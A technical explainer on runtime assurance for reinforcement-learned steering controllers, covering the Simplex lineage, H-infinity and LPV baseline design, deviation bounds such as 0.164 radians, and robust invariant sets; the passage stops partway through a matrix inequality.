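# Runtime Assurance for Learned Vehicle Controllers: Robust Baselines and Supervisors That Bound Deviation

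## The learned controller, the robust baseline and the supervisor

Runtime assurance is a way of using a controller that nobody can fully verify in advance. Trusted components run beside the untrusted controller, check its commands while the machine is operating, and change or replace any that could lead to harm. The idea dates from work on industrial control and aircraft in the 1990s. On a road vehicle, the untrusted part can be a neural network that learned to steer by trial and error, and the trusted part can be a conventional controller that engineers derived from a model of the vehicle. Engineers use the learned controller because it can drive faster or use less energy, and they include the conventional one because they can calculate its worst-case behavior.

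A one-tenth-scale test car is entering a bend. The conventional controller computes a steering angle of 0.10 radians, and the learned controller proposes 0.30, which would cut the corner and save time. A supervisor receives both commands and the state of the car, and must produce a single angle before the next control step. If that angle may differ from the conventional one by at most 0.164 radians (about nine degrees), the supervisor reduces the learned command to 0.264. The two starting angles are illustrative, but the limit comes from *Optimal Motion Design for Autonomous Vehicles With Learning Aided Robust Control* (Lelkó and Németh, 2024), which uses it for a simulated car of this type. The paper's supervised controller took between 4.7 and 29 milliseconds per step in simulations on a desktop computer. At its top speed of 3.5 metres per second, the simulated car travels about ten centimetres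 in 29 milliseconds.

### The control loop and what training optimises

In a control loop, sensors measure the vehicle's position and motion, a controller converts the measurements into commands, and the steering and motor carry them out. The sensors then measure the new position and speed, and the cycle repeats. A poor command therefore changes the situation in which the controller computes the next one, and a series of overcorrections can grow into a swerve.

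Lelkó and Németh's car takes two commands, a steering angle and a reference speed. The learned controller computes both from the positions of five points on the centreline of the track, spaced half a metre apart and covering 2.5 metres of road. The conventional controller steers using only the lateral error, which is the sideways distance between the car and the path it should follow.

Reinforcement learning produces the learned controller by trial and error, in this case in a simulator. After every step a formula, the reward, scores what the car has just done. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters so that the expected sum of future rewards grows, with distant rewards counting for less. In slightly simplified notation, Lelkó and Németh's reward is

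R = p − A·e² − B·δ²

where p is the progress along the centreline since the last step, e the lateral error, δ the steering angle, and A and B are weights that the designer picks. With B at zero and A at 0.01, the trained car finished a simulated lap in 12.5 seconds and strayed up to 0.75 metres from the centreline. With A at 30 it took 13.55 seconds and strayed at most 0.26 metres. So the designer can buy accuracy with time. But the reward puts a price on lateral error, not a limit, and a sufficiently profitable shortcut is worth the price.

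*On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a policy (the trained mapping from measurements to commands) that went straight from training to a real F1TENTH car, the same one-tenth-scale type. The policy beat a state-of-the-art model predictive controller, which at every step solves an optimisation problem over the next moments of driving. It also beat expert human drivers, which reinforcement learning had not done before in remote-controlled car racing.

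### Why good test results give no bound

Testing does not bound what a network will do in the next bend. A network with a true failure rate of 0.3 percent would still get through 1,000 randomly drawn scenarios without failing about one time in twenty. Such a test supports a claim about how often the network fails in scenarios drawn the same way, but gives no information about how far the car strays when it does fail. With a proof from a vehicle model, one inequality can cover every disturbance up to a given size, including those nobody thought to test.

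Németh (2022) argues in *Analysis and Synthesis Methods for the Optimal Design of Control Systems* that no quantity or quality of training samples can guarantee against a loss of performance in an emergency, or against faults and disturbances. Techniques exist for proving properties of neural networks, but Lelkó and Németh found that they apply only to special kinds of control problem or network. As of late 2026, the position isn't much better for larger models. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) describe severe scaling problems when engineers apply formal verification directly to foundation models, the large general-purpose networks now entering vehicles and robots. They add that strong benchmark results don't establish that the complete system behaves correctly.

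Lelkó and Németh's test on a real car illustrates what a scenario list can miss. Without the supervisor, the learned controller drove one full lap and left the track on the second. It took a turn too fast and the car's body rolled, which disturbed the laser scanner's readings and made the car's estimate of its own position unreliable. The steering oscillated, and the car ran off in the next bend. The training simulator had added noise to the measured track points, but its two-wheel vehicle model did not include roll. With the supervisor, the car completed both laps, more slowly. This is evidence that a supervisor can catch such a failure, but two laps on one indoor track are too few to show how reliably it does so.

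Even a correct command can cause problems if it arrives late. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that graphics processors shorten a network's average response time but make individual delays highly variable, and that this variability can compromise the stability of the control loop.

### Requirements that must hold and requirements that may give way

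Not every requirement needs a guarantee, because losing a second on a lap or braking a bit harshly does no damage, while leaving the lane may. Németh divides requirements into primary and secondary ones on this basis. Primary requirements, such as a limit on tracking error, must hold for as long as the vehicle operates. Secondary requirements, such as comfort and energy consumption, matter in ordinary driving but may be relaxed in a critical situation, for instance when the system predicts a collision. Lelkó and Németh treat travel time as secondary, and their racing exercise consists of improving it without violating the lateral limit.

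Mathematically, a safety requirement is an inequality that must hold at every moment, such as |e| ≤ e_max, whereas a secondary requirement is a quantity the designer wants to keep small over the whole drive, and no single bad moment violates it.

Whether a quantity is a matter of safety or performance depends on the application. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) already makes this distinction. Its safety specifications rule out states in which damage or injury occurs, and it treats tracking error as a matter of performance. That seems reasonable for a machine that follows a set point a little loosely. On a road, a large enough tracking error puts the car in the oncoming lane, so the SZTAKI work treats a limit on it as a safety requirement.

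The minimum performance level is the worst result on the safety requirements that the design permits, whatever the learned controller proposes. Lelkó and Németh set it at a lateral error of 0.92 metres, the largest error their conventional controller produced in simulation with the limit on departures at 0.164 radians. That is a generous allowance for a car roughly 30 centimetres wide, but even a poor minimum level helps a track or road designer work out how much room the car needs. The figure comes from simulation, however, and proving that the car can never exceed it is a separate and harder task.

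### One equation, three components

The whole arrangement fits in one line:

u = u_R + Δ, with |Δ| ≤ Δ_max

Here u_R is the command from the conventional controller, called the baseline controller from here on, and u is the command that the vehicle executes. The difference between them, Δ, is the deviation. Designers fix the deviation bound, Δ_max, before the vehicle drives. The learned controller's proposal, u_L, affects u only through Δ, which the supervisor picks so that u comes as close to u_L as the bound and any further checks allow.

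The baseline controller must meet the safety requirements even if the learned controller continually alters its command by up to Δ_max. Designers achieve this with robust control, such as H-infinity design, which limits the effect of the worst-case disturbance on the vehicle. They treat the deviation as a disturbance, like a gust of wind. The supervisor keeps the deviation within Δ_max. The learned controller improves speed or economy, but the minimum performance level does not depend on it. A larger Δ_max lets the learned controller change the command more, but it also requires a more conservative baseline.

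Németh's thesis has a more general rule, u = ρ·u_R + Δ, in which the supervisor may also scale the baseline's command by a factor ρ within preset limits. Setting ρ to 1 gives the simple sum. Since ρ changes during driving, the general rule requires linear parameter-varying (LPV) design, a form of robust control for models whose coefficients vary.

The safety argument depends only on the size of Δ, not on the network's layers or training data, or even on whether the learned controller is a network. Designers can therefore treat the learned controller as a black box and replace it without redesigning the rest of the system. Lelkó and Németh mention that this would allow a controller that learned from examples instead of rewards, one that takes video frames as input, or one that runs in the cloud while the baseline and the supervisor stay on the vehicle.

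Lelkó and Németh choose Δ_max partly by measuring how far the executed command stays from u_L in simulation, so the choice depends on the learned controller they tested. If a new controller is used with the same Δ_max, the limit on Δ still holds, but the car may drive worse than it could. The black-box argument also covers only bad commands, not bad measurements. If body roll corrupts a position estimate that the baseline also uses, staying close to the baseline's command does not help much.

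### From factory upgrades to steering

These designs descend from the Simplex architecture, which did not involve learning. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed it for plants where people were afraid to update the software. Their 1995 report describes a research department that had improved a production process and a line manager who didn't want the improvement, because the last change to the control code had stopped the process and cost thousands of dollars. The standard protection at the time was to run copies of the software on several computers and use the majority's output. Sha and colleagues noted that this is useless for upgrades, because a new version has no effect until most of the copies run it, and by then a bug in it can bring the system down.

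Simplex instead lets two different controllers coexist, provided that both satisfy the same stated requirements. The new software runs the plant, and a trusted controller takes over if the plant breaks a constraint. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a personal computer balancing an inverted pendulum. They invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any application-level bugs they liked. These changes could improve the balancing but not worsen it. *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated the method on a vapour-deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing.

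Sha stated the principle in general form in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, interpreted it as a way to combine any two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates it with sorting. Bubble sort is slow, but programmers can prove it correct. Suppose a much faster program is too hard to prove correct. The system runs the fast program with a time limit, lets it reorder items but not alter them, and checks whether the output is in order. If the output is late or wrong, the system uses bubble sort instead. The result is therefore always correct, and the worst-case running time is known.

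A steering command can't be checked this way, because there is often no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha instead checks the state the command would lead to. The command goes through only if the simple controller could still stabilise the system from that state. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is new and complex. Its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747 and that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in states from which the secondary one could still fly it.

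That protection assumes that the backup controller still suits the machine. A physical failure can change how the machine responds, and then the original Simplex design may not work. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, adds robust control to cover physical failures as well as software ones.

The version in the steering example comes from SZTAKI, the Institute for Computer Science and Control in Budapest. *Robust LPV design with neural network for the steering control* (Németh, 2019) was an early step, and in July 2020 Németh and Gáspár set out the general framework in a short magazine article. They had applied it to steering, cruise control and overtaking, all in simulation. Their baseline uses only onboard measurements, so the guarantee still holds if the internet connection is lost. Later work moved to small cars, including Lelkó and Németh's (2025) steering controller for indoor vehicles.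 Simplex keeps its trusted controller on standby, whereas the deviation-bound version of the SZTAKI framework uses the baseline's command at every step and limits how far the learned controller can move the car's actual command away from it.

Researchers still use Simplex. Nesti and colleagues ran it with neural controllers on a pendulum and a rover, keeping the network and the safety functions in isolated environments on a single chip. Zheng and colleagues make it the runtime layer of their research agenda.

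### Ways to intervene

Limiting the deviation keeps the executed command within Δ_max of the baseline's at every step. Switching executes the learned controller's command unaltered until a monitor switches control to the baseline. This must happen while the vehicle is still in the recoverable set, the states from which the baseline can bring it back safely. Blending executes a weighted mix of the two commands and gives the baseline more weight as the danger grows. A safety filter changes the learned controller's command as little as possible to satisfy the safety constraints.

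Actual supervisors combine these approaches. Lelkó and Németh's supervisor computes the command closest to u_L, as a safety filter would, but subject to the deviation bound and a condition on the predicted lateral error. If no command satisfies both, it sets Δ to zero and commands maximum braking, which amounts to a switch.

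## Designing the baseline and choosing how much deviation it must tolerate

The engineer designs the baseline to tolerate deviations of up to Δ_max in either direction. This involves modeling the deviation as a disturbance to the vehicle, weighting the errors by importance, and looking for a Δ_max at which an acceptable controller still exists.

### The vehicle model

For steering, engineers usually merge the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, which gives the two-wheel or "bicycle" model. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroDOB*, write it in terms of the errors that the controller should remove: the lateral error e and the heading error θ, which is the angle between the car and the path. With dots for rates of change, the model is

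ë = −[2(C_f + C_r)/(m·v)]·ė + [2(C_f + C_r)/m]·θ − [2(C_f·l_f − C_r·l_r)/(m·v)]·θ̇ + [2C_f/m]·u

θ̈ = −[2(C_f·l_f − C_r·l_r)/(I·v)]·ė + [2(C_f·l_f − C_r·l_r)/I]·θ − [2(C_f·l_f² + C_r·l_r²)/(I·v)]·θ̇ + [2C_f·l_f/I]·u

Here u is the steering angle, v the forward speed, m the mass, I the car's inertia about its vertical axis, and l_f and l_r the distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles. C_f and C_r are the cornering stiffnesses of the tyres, meaning the sideways force per radian of angle between the direction a tyre points and the direction it moves. Each equation also has a term for the road's curvature.

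Nezami, Abbas and colleagues (2022), in *Robust tube-based LPV-MPC for autonomous lane keeping*, use the same model with the data of a 2,500-kilogram car. At 25 metres per second their figures give

ë = −11.0·ė + 275·θ + 4.0·θ̇ + 122·u

θ̈ = 1.9·ė − 48·θ − 12.4·θ̇ + 76·u

So a hundredth of a radian of steering, a little over half a degree, initially accelerates the car sideways at about 1.2 m/s². If x is the vector of the four quantities e, ė, θ and θ̇, both equations fit into the state-space form

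ẋ = A·x + B·u + E·r

where r is the rate at which the road turns and the matrices A, B and E hold the coefficients. Substituting u = u_R + Δ gives

ẋ = A·x + B·u_R + B·Δ + E·r

The term B·Δ now represents the learned controller in the model, and the designer assumes nothing about the deviation Δ except that it never exceeds Δ_max. This substitution is exact because the model is linear in the steering angle. It is also pessimistic. Although the deviation improves the driving most of the time, the design has to allow for a Δ that steers the wrong way at the worst moment.

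Lelkó and Németh make the same substitution with a shorter state vector, containing only the sideways velocity and the yaw rate (how fast the car turns about its vertical axis). Németh, Fazekas and colleagues (2023), in *LPV-based Control Design with Guarantees*, add the lateral position. Rebuilding either design also requires the heading, which the four-state model already includes, because a car that points away from the path drifts away from it. Lelkó and Németh's printed yaw equation has a sign error. It adds the slip angles of the front and rear tyres, as their sideways-force equation does, but the rear tyre turns the car the opposite way, so its term needs a minus sign.

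All these models assume that tyre force grows in proportion to slip. Lelkó and Németh train their network in a simulator with a nonlinear tyre formula and a steering lag, but design the baseline without either. A large deviation can therefore push the car out of the range where the baseline's proof applies. A deviation bound also applies only to one vehicle and one range of speeds. Lelkó and Németh's bound for their small car is 0.164 radians. On Nezami and colleagues' full-size car at 25 metres per second, the linear model predicts that a deviation of this size would cause a sideways acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice gravity, which ordinary road tyres can't deliver.

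### Lateral error, steering effort and their weights

The designer next specifies the performance outputs, the quantities that the baseline should keep small. Lelkó and Németh use two:

z₁ = y_ref − y

z₂ = u_R + Δ

The first is the lateral error, the difference between the reference position and the actual one, which represents the safety requirement. The second is the steering effort. It includes the deviation because the steering mechanism has to deliver the sum of the baseline command and the deviation, and once the wheels reach their stop, further commands from the baseline have no effect.

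An error in metres and an effort in radians aren't comparable, so the designer rescales every signal with a weighting function. Németh and colleagues use these, along with one for measurement noise:

W_Δ = Δ_max

W_ref = y_ref,max / (T_ref·s + 1)

W_z1 = (1/e_max) / (T_e·s + 1)

W_z2 = 1/δ_max

Weights on the inputs turn a signal of size 1 into one of realistic size, so W_Δ is the deviation bound. Weights on the outputs do the reverse, scaling the largest acceptable lateral error, e_max, and the largest acceptable steering angle, δ_max, to 1. The factor 1/(T·s + 1), where s is the Laplace frequency variable, passes slow signals unchanged and shrinks fast ones, and the time constant T sets the boundary between them. W_ref therefore describes a reference path that changes gradually, and W_z1 makes a brief lateral error count for less than a lasting one.

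Because W_Δ is constant, the design allows the deviation to jump from one limit to the other between two control steps. Németh treats a related case, in which the network supplies the reference signal instead of the steering command, with a weight of the form Δ_max/(T₂·s² + T₁·s + 1). This assumes that the deviation changes gradually, which permits a less conservative controller, but the supervisor must then limit how fast the deviation changes as well as how large it becomes.

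### The energy gain and the matrix inequality

With the signals rescaled, one number can summarise the loop. The energy of a signal is the integral of its square over time. Let w contain the disturbances, here the reference path and the deviation, and let z contain the two weighted outputs. The energy gain γ is the smallest number for which

∫|z|² dt ≤ γ² · ∫|w|² dt

holds for every disturbance of finite energy when the car starts on the path. (Strictly, then, γ² is the ratio of the energies and γ its square root.) H-infinity design looks for the controller with the lowest γ. A γ below 1 means that weighted outputs never carry more energy than weighted disturbances. It does not mean that the lateral error stays below e_max at every instant, because that depends on the peak gain.

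Nobody can try every disturbance. The designer looks instead for a function V(x) = xᵀXx, with X a symmetric positive definite matrix, that acts as a store of energy inside the loop. Suppose that at every moment, whatever the state and the disturbance,

dV/dt + (1/γ)·|z|² − γ·|w|² < 0

Then the store never gains more than the disturbance supplies minus what the outputs use up. Adding this up over a whole drive that starts with an empty store gives ∫|z|² < γ²·∫|w|², which is the required bound. For a linear loop ẋ = A_c·x + B_c·w, z = C_c·x + D_c·w, the condition is equivalent to a single matrix inequality, in which the matrix with the rows

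[A_cᵀX + XA_c, XB_c, C_cᵀ]

[B_cᵀX, −γI, D_cᵀ]

[C_c, D_c, −γI]

must be negative definite. The top left block on its own is the classical test that the loop is stable without disturbances, and the other blocks add the limit on amplification. A numerical solver searches for X and the controller's matrices while it lowers γ. If it succeeds, X is a certificate that covers every deviation signal at once. Lelkó and Németh's paper and Németh's thesis both print the top left block as A_cX + XA_cᵀ, which belongs to a different arrangement of the same test and doesn't fit the other blocks.

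On a slow small car, the trade-off behind all this is simple enough to work out by hand. Lelkó and Németh (2025), in *Safe Robust Framework for Reinforcement Learning-based Control of Indoor Vehicles*, neglect tyre slip, hold the speed constant and use a baseline with just two gains, u_R = −P₁·e − P₂·θ. With wheelbase l, their linearised model then becomes

ë + (v·P₂/l)·ė + (v²·P₁/l)·e = (v²/l)·Δ

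The loop is stable whenever the car drives forward and both gains are positive. A constant deviation pushes the car off the path until the baseline's correction cancels it, at e = Δ/P₁. If P₁ is, for example, 1 radian per metre and the deviation is 0.164 radians, the car settles 16 centimetres off the path. Doubling P₁ halves that offset. But the paper limits the steering to 0.35 radians, and with the higher gain a lateral error of less than 18 centimetres is enough to reach that limit. The deviation can also use up 0.164 of the 0.35 radians, which leaves the baseline 0.186 for following the road and correcting errors. Lelkó and Németh (2025) describe the same conflict in general terms, noting that higher gains suppress the deviation better but make saturation more likely. H-infinity design sets this trade-off through the weights on z₁ and z₂.

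### A speed that the tyres can support

The steering design assumes that the tyres have grip to spare, so the baseline also needs a safe speed. A car that follows a path of curvature κ (one divided by the radius) at speed v accelerates sideways at v²·κ. Lelkó and Németh therefore require

v²·κ ≤ a_y,max, or v ≤ √(a_y,max/κ)

where a_y,max is the largest sideways acceleration that the tyres can support. With a_y,max at 4 m/s², a road car may take a bend of 50 metres' radius at 14.1 metres per second, about 51 kilometres per hour. If a wet surface halves the available acceleration, the limit falls to 10 metres per second, or 36 kilometres per hour. On a straight the formula allows infinite speed, so a separate maximum applies there.

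In practice the path is a list of evenly spaced points, and the software estimates κ by numerical differentiation. Curvature depends on second derivatives, which amplify small errors in the points. A designer who takes the path from a sensor should therefore smooth it first. The rule also treats each point of the path separately, so it doesn't account for braking distance. A small car travelling at 3.5 metres per second towards a bend with a radius of 1.5 metres must slow to about 2.4 metres per second by the time it arrives, and at a deceleration of 4 m/s² it has to start braking almost 80 centimetres before the bend.

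The rule uses the curvature of the centreline, but the deviation can make the car turn more sharply than the centreline does. On a car with a 0.3-metre wheelbase at 3.5 metres per second, 0.164 radians of extra steering corresponds to 6.8 m/s² of sideways acceleration if the tyres don't slip. If a designer sets a_y,max at the real limit of the tyres, no grip is left for the learned controller's extra steering. When Lelkó and Németh drove their real car, the safe speed also mattered more than the steering limit. The supervisor accepted the learned steering commands most of the time, while the safe speed profile mostly determined the speed.

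### Scheduling the baseline on speed and on a multiplier

An H-infinity controller is designed for one fixed set of coefficients, but several coefficients of the vehicle model contain 1/v, where v is the vehicle's speed. For Nezami and colleagues' car, the coefficient that damps sideways motion is −18.3 at 15 metres per second and −9.2 at 30. A fixed controller has to treat this difference as uncertainty, which makes it conservative at every speed. An LPV controller adjusts to the measured speed.

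The same ability makes room for the multiplier ρ in Németh's general rule, u = ρ·u_R + Δ, and the model becomes

ẋ = A(v)·x + ρ·B·u_R + B·Δ + E·r

The deviation remains an unknown disturbance, but the multiplier ρ is available to the baseline at every step, so the baseline can take it into account. The multiplier helps in bends, where the baseline is already steering hard. If the baseline commands 0.10 radians, the supervisor needs a deviation of 0.164 to execute 0.264 without a multiplier. If ρ may go up to 2, a deviation of 0.064 is enough, because 2 × 0.10 + 0.064 = 0.264. On a straight, where the baseline's command u_R is close to zero, the multiplier has almost no effect, and the smaller deviation bound keeps the car close to the baseline's path.

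A multiplier ρ of 2 doubles the baseline's reaction to every error, and a multiplier near zero nearly disconnects it, so the design has to keep the loop stable over the whole range of ρ. Németh requires the lower limit to be positive, since a negative value would reverse the steering.

The matrix inequality must now hold for every combination of speed and multiplier, which gives infinitely many inequalities. Németh replaces them with a finite grid. Ten speeds and five multipliers, for example, give 50 inequalities that the solver must satisfy together. The proof assumes the grid is fine enough for the inequality to hold between grid points too. All the inequalities share one matrix X, which makes the problem harder to solve but allows the parameters to change arbitrarily fast. The design needs this freedom because the supervisor may pick a new ρ at every control step. If the range of ρ or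 Δ is too wide, the inequalities may have no solution.

A standard H-infinity or LPV controller also adds implementation work because it has as many internal states as the vehicle model and the weights combined. In *Self-Scheduling Robust Preview Controllers for Path Tracking and Autonomous Vehicles*, Boyali, Lyu and colleagues (2020) avoid this by restricting their LPV steering design to static feedback, a set of gains with no internal states.

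Németh and colleagues kept the LPV baseline the same and tested it with two neural networks, one trained on a restrained driver model and one on an aggressive one. They simulated about 24 kilometres of road modelled on an urban route in Budapest, with an aggressive driver model taking part in every run. The lateral error stayed between −1.62 and 1.49 metres with either network, and also when the driver model steered alone. An error of 1.6 metres would take a car 1.8 metres wide out of a 3.5-metre lane, because it has only 0.85 metres to spare on each side when centred. Since the driver model alone produced the same range of errors, the runs are little evidence of how tightly the baseline could hold the path.

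### The bound and the baseline depend on each other

Δ_max appears in the weight W_Δ, so the designer needs it before computing the baseline. But whether a given Δ_max is any good depends on how cautious the resulting baseline is. Németh acknowledges this circularity and breaks it by iteration:

1. Start with wide ranges for ρ and Δ, with the lower limit of ρ just above zero.
2. Design the LPV baseline for these ranges.
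3. Simulate the complete system in various scenarios and record the commands of both controllers.
4. Let a numerical optimiser adjust the ranges so as to reduce a cost.
5. Repeat the design, the simulations and the adjustment until the cost stops falling.

For a single command, the cost is

R·(ρ_max − ρ_min) + D·(Δ_max − Δ_min) + T·Ē

where Ē is the average relative difference between the executed command and the learned controller's, and R, D and T are positive weights that the designer picks. (The thesis subtracts the absolute values of the two deviation limits, which would make the second term zero for any symmetric range. The width of the range is evidently what it needs.) The first two terms favour narrow ranges and a sharper baseline, and the third favours ranges wide enough for the learned controller's commands to pass.

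Németh points out that a high T is risky because it keeps the executed command close to the learned one even in scenarios where the learned controller performs badly, which lowers the minimum performance level. If that level is unacceptable, or if the supervisor reaches the limits too often, the designer changes the weights and repeats the full LPV design and the simulations. The first round can also fail outright because the matrix inequalities may have no solution for wide ranges, so the ranges must be wide but still feasible.

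Lelkó and Németh simplify the problem. They drop the multiplier, make the steering bound symmetric, fix the bounds on the speed command in advance, and search for the one number that remains. For each candidate Δ_max they compute a new H-infinity baseline, simulate the car on varied tracks with measurement noise, and evaluate

J = Q₁·Σ|u_steer − u_L,steer| + Q₂·Σ|u_speed − u_L,speed| + Q₃

The sums add up, over the time steps of a simulation, how far the executed steering and speed commands are from those the learned controller proposed. Q₃ is a penalty for failing to complete the track within the allowed number of steps. In their example, Q₁ is 10, Q₂ is 1 and Q₃ is 1,000. They look for the lowest J subject to 0 < γ < 1, first on a coarse grid of Δ_max values from 0.01 to 0.5 radians and then on a finer one near the best value. A designer who first computes γ as a function of Δ_max can discard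 the values that violate this constraint before running any simulation.

### Why the search stopped at 0.164 radians

Widening the bound lowered J, because the executed command could come closer to the learned one, but it also raised γ. Lelkó and Németh therefore stopped at a bound of 0.164 radians, where γ was 0.99 and about to reach 1. The largest simulated lateral error with this baseline was 0.92 metres, which they used as both the minimum performance level and the supervisor's limit.

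At the low end of the grid, with a bound of 0.01 radians, the car drove almost entirely on the baseline. Its steering angle and path fluctuated, and it was slower, making one steering movement at about 30 seconds that came at about 28 seconds with the 0.164 bound. As the bound increased, the fluctuation disappeared and the largest lateral error on that test track decreased, even though γ was getting worse. The learned controller performed better in ordinary driving, so giving it more influence improved tracking. This is likely because it takes the track ahead into account, while the baseline reacts only to existing error. γ describes the worst deviation that the bound permits, and no deviation in those runs came close to it.

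Lelkó and Németh thus rejected larger bounds because of their effect on the guarantee, even though J would have continued to fall. Unlike Németh's earlier cost, J has no term that penalises a wide bound, so as long as J keeps falling as the bound widens, the constraint on γ alone determines the chosen bound. Conveniently, a different learned controller would change J but probably not the chosen bound, provided that J still fell with a wider one.

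The 0.164-radian bound is only as meaningful as the weights behind it. A γ of 1 is a natural threshold only because the weights define what counts as an acceptable error and an acceptable steering angle. If the designer tolerates a larger e_max, the weighted error shrinks, γ falls and a wider bound passes the same test. Lelkó and Németh cite other work for the choice of weights but do not list their own, so a reader can follow the procedure but cannot recompute the bound. The 0.92 metres is even less firmly established, because it comes from simulation and does not follow from γ = 0.99.

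Lelkó and Németh list finding a systematic way to select the bounds as an open problem, and suggest designing the bounds and the training together. In *A framework for improving LPV control performance level with reinforcement learning*, Németh, Lelkó and Gáspár (2025) build the hierarchy of LPV controller, supervisor and learned controller into the training process.

### Other controllers that could serve as the baseline

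The equation u = u_R + Δ also applies to baselines other than H-infinity controllers. Kim and colleagues add the output of a neural network to a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared steering effort. They train the network to reproduce the difference between a simulated driver's steering and the regulator's. They prove that if the network's output stays below some limit ε, the car's errors eventually settle within a region whose size depends on ε and on how sharply the road turns. Like the argument behind the matrix inequality, their proof uses a quadratic function of the state that decreases whenever the errors are large compared with the disturbances.

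The LQR's design does not include Δ_max, so the engineer tunes the controller for the undisturbed car and finds out afterwards how much deviation it tolerates. Kim and colleagues' system also has no supervisor to limit the network's output. The last hidden layer has bounded outputs, so some bound ε exists, but it depends on the trained weights and could be far larger than the tyres or the lane allow.

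*Longitudinal-Motion-Aware Lateral Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies a nonlinear alternative, Lyapunov redesign, to steering. This method adds a correction to a controller that stabilises the nominal model, and sizes the correction to a known bound on the uncertainty. Because the deviation and the correction both act through the steering, that bound could include Δ_max. The simplest correction switches abruptly between two values, which makes the steering chatter and wears out the actuator. The paper instead uses a steep but continuous function. The errors then no longer go to zero, but they end up in a region that shrinks as the function gets steeper.

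A predictive controller plans the next few steps by solving an optimisation problem. *Tube-Based Robust Control Strategy for Vision-Guided Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a tube-based form, in which all possible trajectories must lie within a bounded neighbourhood of the plan, called the tube, and the whole tube must satisfy the constraints. This is attractive for a safety argument because a lateral limit in metres goes directly into the design, whereas the γ used in H-infinity design is less concrete. The drawback is that a tube covering every possible disturbance makes the controller cautious, since it leaves little room for the plan. The same paper describes a variant that uses probability distributions to regain some of that room.

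Nezami and colleagues work through such a design for a full-size car. They first compute a robust invariant set, which is a set of states that a suitable feedback controller can keep the car in under any allowed disturbance. The set has 93 corners in four dimensions. To plan five steps of 0.1 seconds, the controller must then handle 1,770 inequality constraints at every step, while an H-infinity or LPV controller needs only a few matrix multiplications. If the range of road curvature changes, the engineers must recompute the set. In the simulated example, the car started 3.27 metres from the centreline of a ten-metre-wide lane and returned to the centreline without violating any constraints.

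The design by Nezami and colleagues can't yet serve as a baseline for a learned controller. It builds on proofs that the optimisation always has a solution and that the loop is stable. They state that these proofs don't carry over when an additive disturbance is present, although they saw no failure in simulation. The learned controller's deviation from the baseline is an additive disturbance, and it would be far bigger than those they allowed for, which change each component of the state by at most 0.01 per step. With their coefficients, a steering deviation of about 0.0008 radians, a twentieth of a degree, already reaches that limit. A useful Δ_max would require a much larger invariant set, which might not fit inside a normal lane.

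For a car that drives in a narrow speed range, the H-infinity design is the easiest to justify, since it needs one matrix inequality and very little computation on board. A road car that has to cover town and motorway speeds needs LPV scheduling or an equivalent. The tube-based approach becomes worthwhile if the missing proofs can be restored, because it would replace a simulated lateral limit with a computed one. Designers can also combine the methods. *Fast Zonotope-Tube-based LPV-MPC for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses an H-infinity controller to compute the tube for an LPV predictive controller, and compares that tube with an LQR-based one in a simulated race with side wind and road slope as disturbances.

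## What a bounded deviation guarantees about the vehicle's path

Because the deviation bound limits a steering angle and the safety requirement limits a distance, connecting them requires a proof about the baseline loop, which is the vehicle and the baseline controller acting together. Readers can easily assume that this proof covers more than it does.

### Close to the baseline's command, or close to the path

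If the supervisor works, |u − u_R| ≤ Δ_max holds at every control step. This property, containment of the command, needs no vehicle model and holds for any learned controller, on ice as well as on dry asphalt, because it only compares two numbers inside a computer. Containment of the state is a separate property, which requires the lateral error, the heading error and the other quantities that describe the car's motion to stay inside a set known to be safe.

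Keeping each executed command within Δ_max of u_R also does not guarantee that the car stays near the path the baseline would have driven alone. The baseline computes u_R for the car's current state, which earlier deviations have already changed. After ten seconds of deviations, the car may be somewhere the baseline would never have taken it, even though every command stayed within the bound.

With a bad baseline, a car can drift steadily away from its path even though the deviation in its steering command stays within the limit. Suppose the baseline steers only to keep the car parallel to the road, at one radian of steering per radian of heading error, and ignores the lateral error. If the learned controller adds a constant 0.03 radians of steering, about 1.7 degrees, the car turns until its heading error reaches 0.03 radians, where the baseline's correction cancels the deviation. The car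 then continues in that direction, drifting three centimetres sideways for every metre it travels, and is about three metres off the path after 100 metres.

Limiting how far the command can deviate from the baseline command guarantees that the vehicle stays in a safe set only if someone has proved that this particular baseline keeps it there under every deviation up to Δ_max, including one that never stops.

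### A set the vehicle cannot leave

The usual tool for such a proof is a robust invariant set. Nezami and colleagues define it for a car whose state changes from one control step to the next as

x_{k+1} = A(p_k)·x_k + B·u_k + w_k

where p is one divided by the speed, w is a disturbance and the feedback law is u_k = K(p_k)·x_k. A set S is robustly invariant if x_k in S always leads to x_{k+1} in S, for every speed in the permitted range and every disturbance in the permitted range. Their definition also requires S to respect the limits on the state, such as the edge of the lane, and the feedback law to stay within the steering limits everywhere in S. In a supervised car, the term B·Δ is part of w.

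The definition covers only one step, but that step ends in S, so the same argument applies to every later step. A car that starts in S therefore stays in S, however long the deviation lasts.

For a linear loop, an ellipsoid is the easiest shape to test. Abdelraouf, Immanuel and Feron (2022), in *Computing Bounds on L∞-induced Norm for Linear Time Invariant Systems*, call a set of this kind "inescapable". Take V(x) = xᵀPx with P positive definite, let the set be all states with V ≤ 1, and scale the deviation so that its largest value is 1. The set is inescapable if, for some positive α,

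dV/dt ≤ α·(Δ² − V)

At the edge of the set V equals 1, and Δ² is never more than 1, so the right side is zero or negative and V cannot grow past the edge. For the loop ẋ = A·x + B·Δ, where A already includes the baseline's feedback, this is the same as requiring the matrix with the rows

[AᵀP + PA + αP, PB]

[BᵀP, −α]

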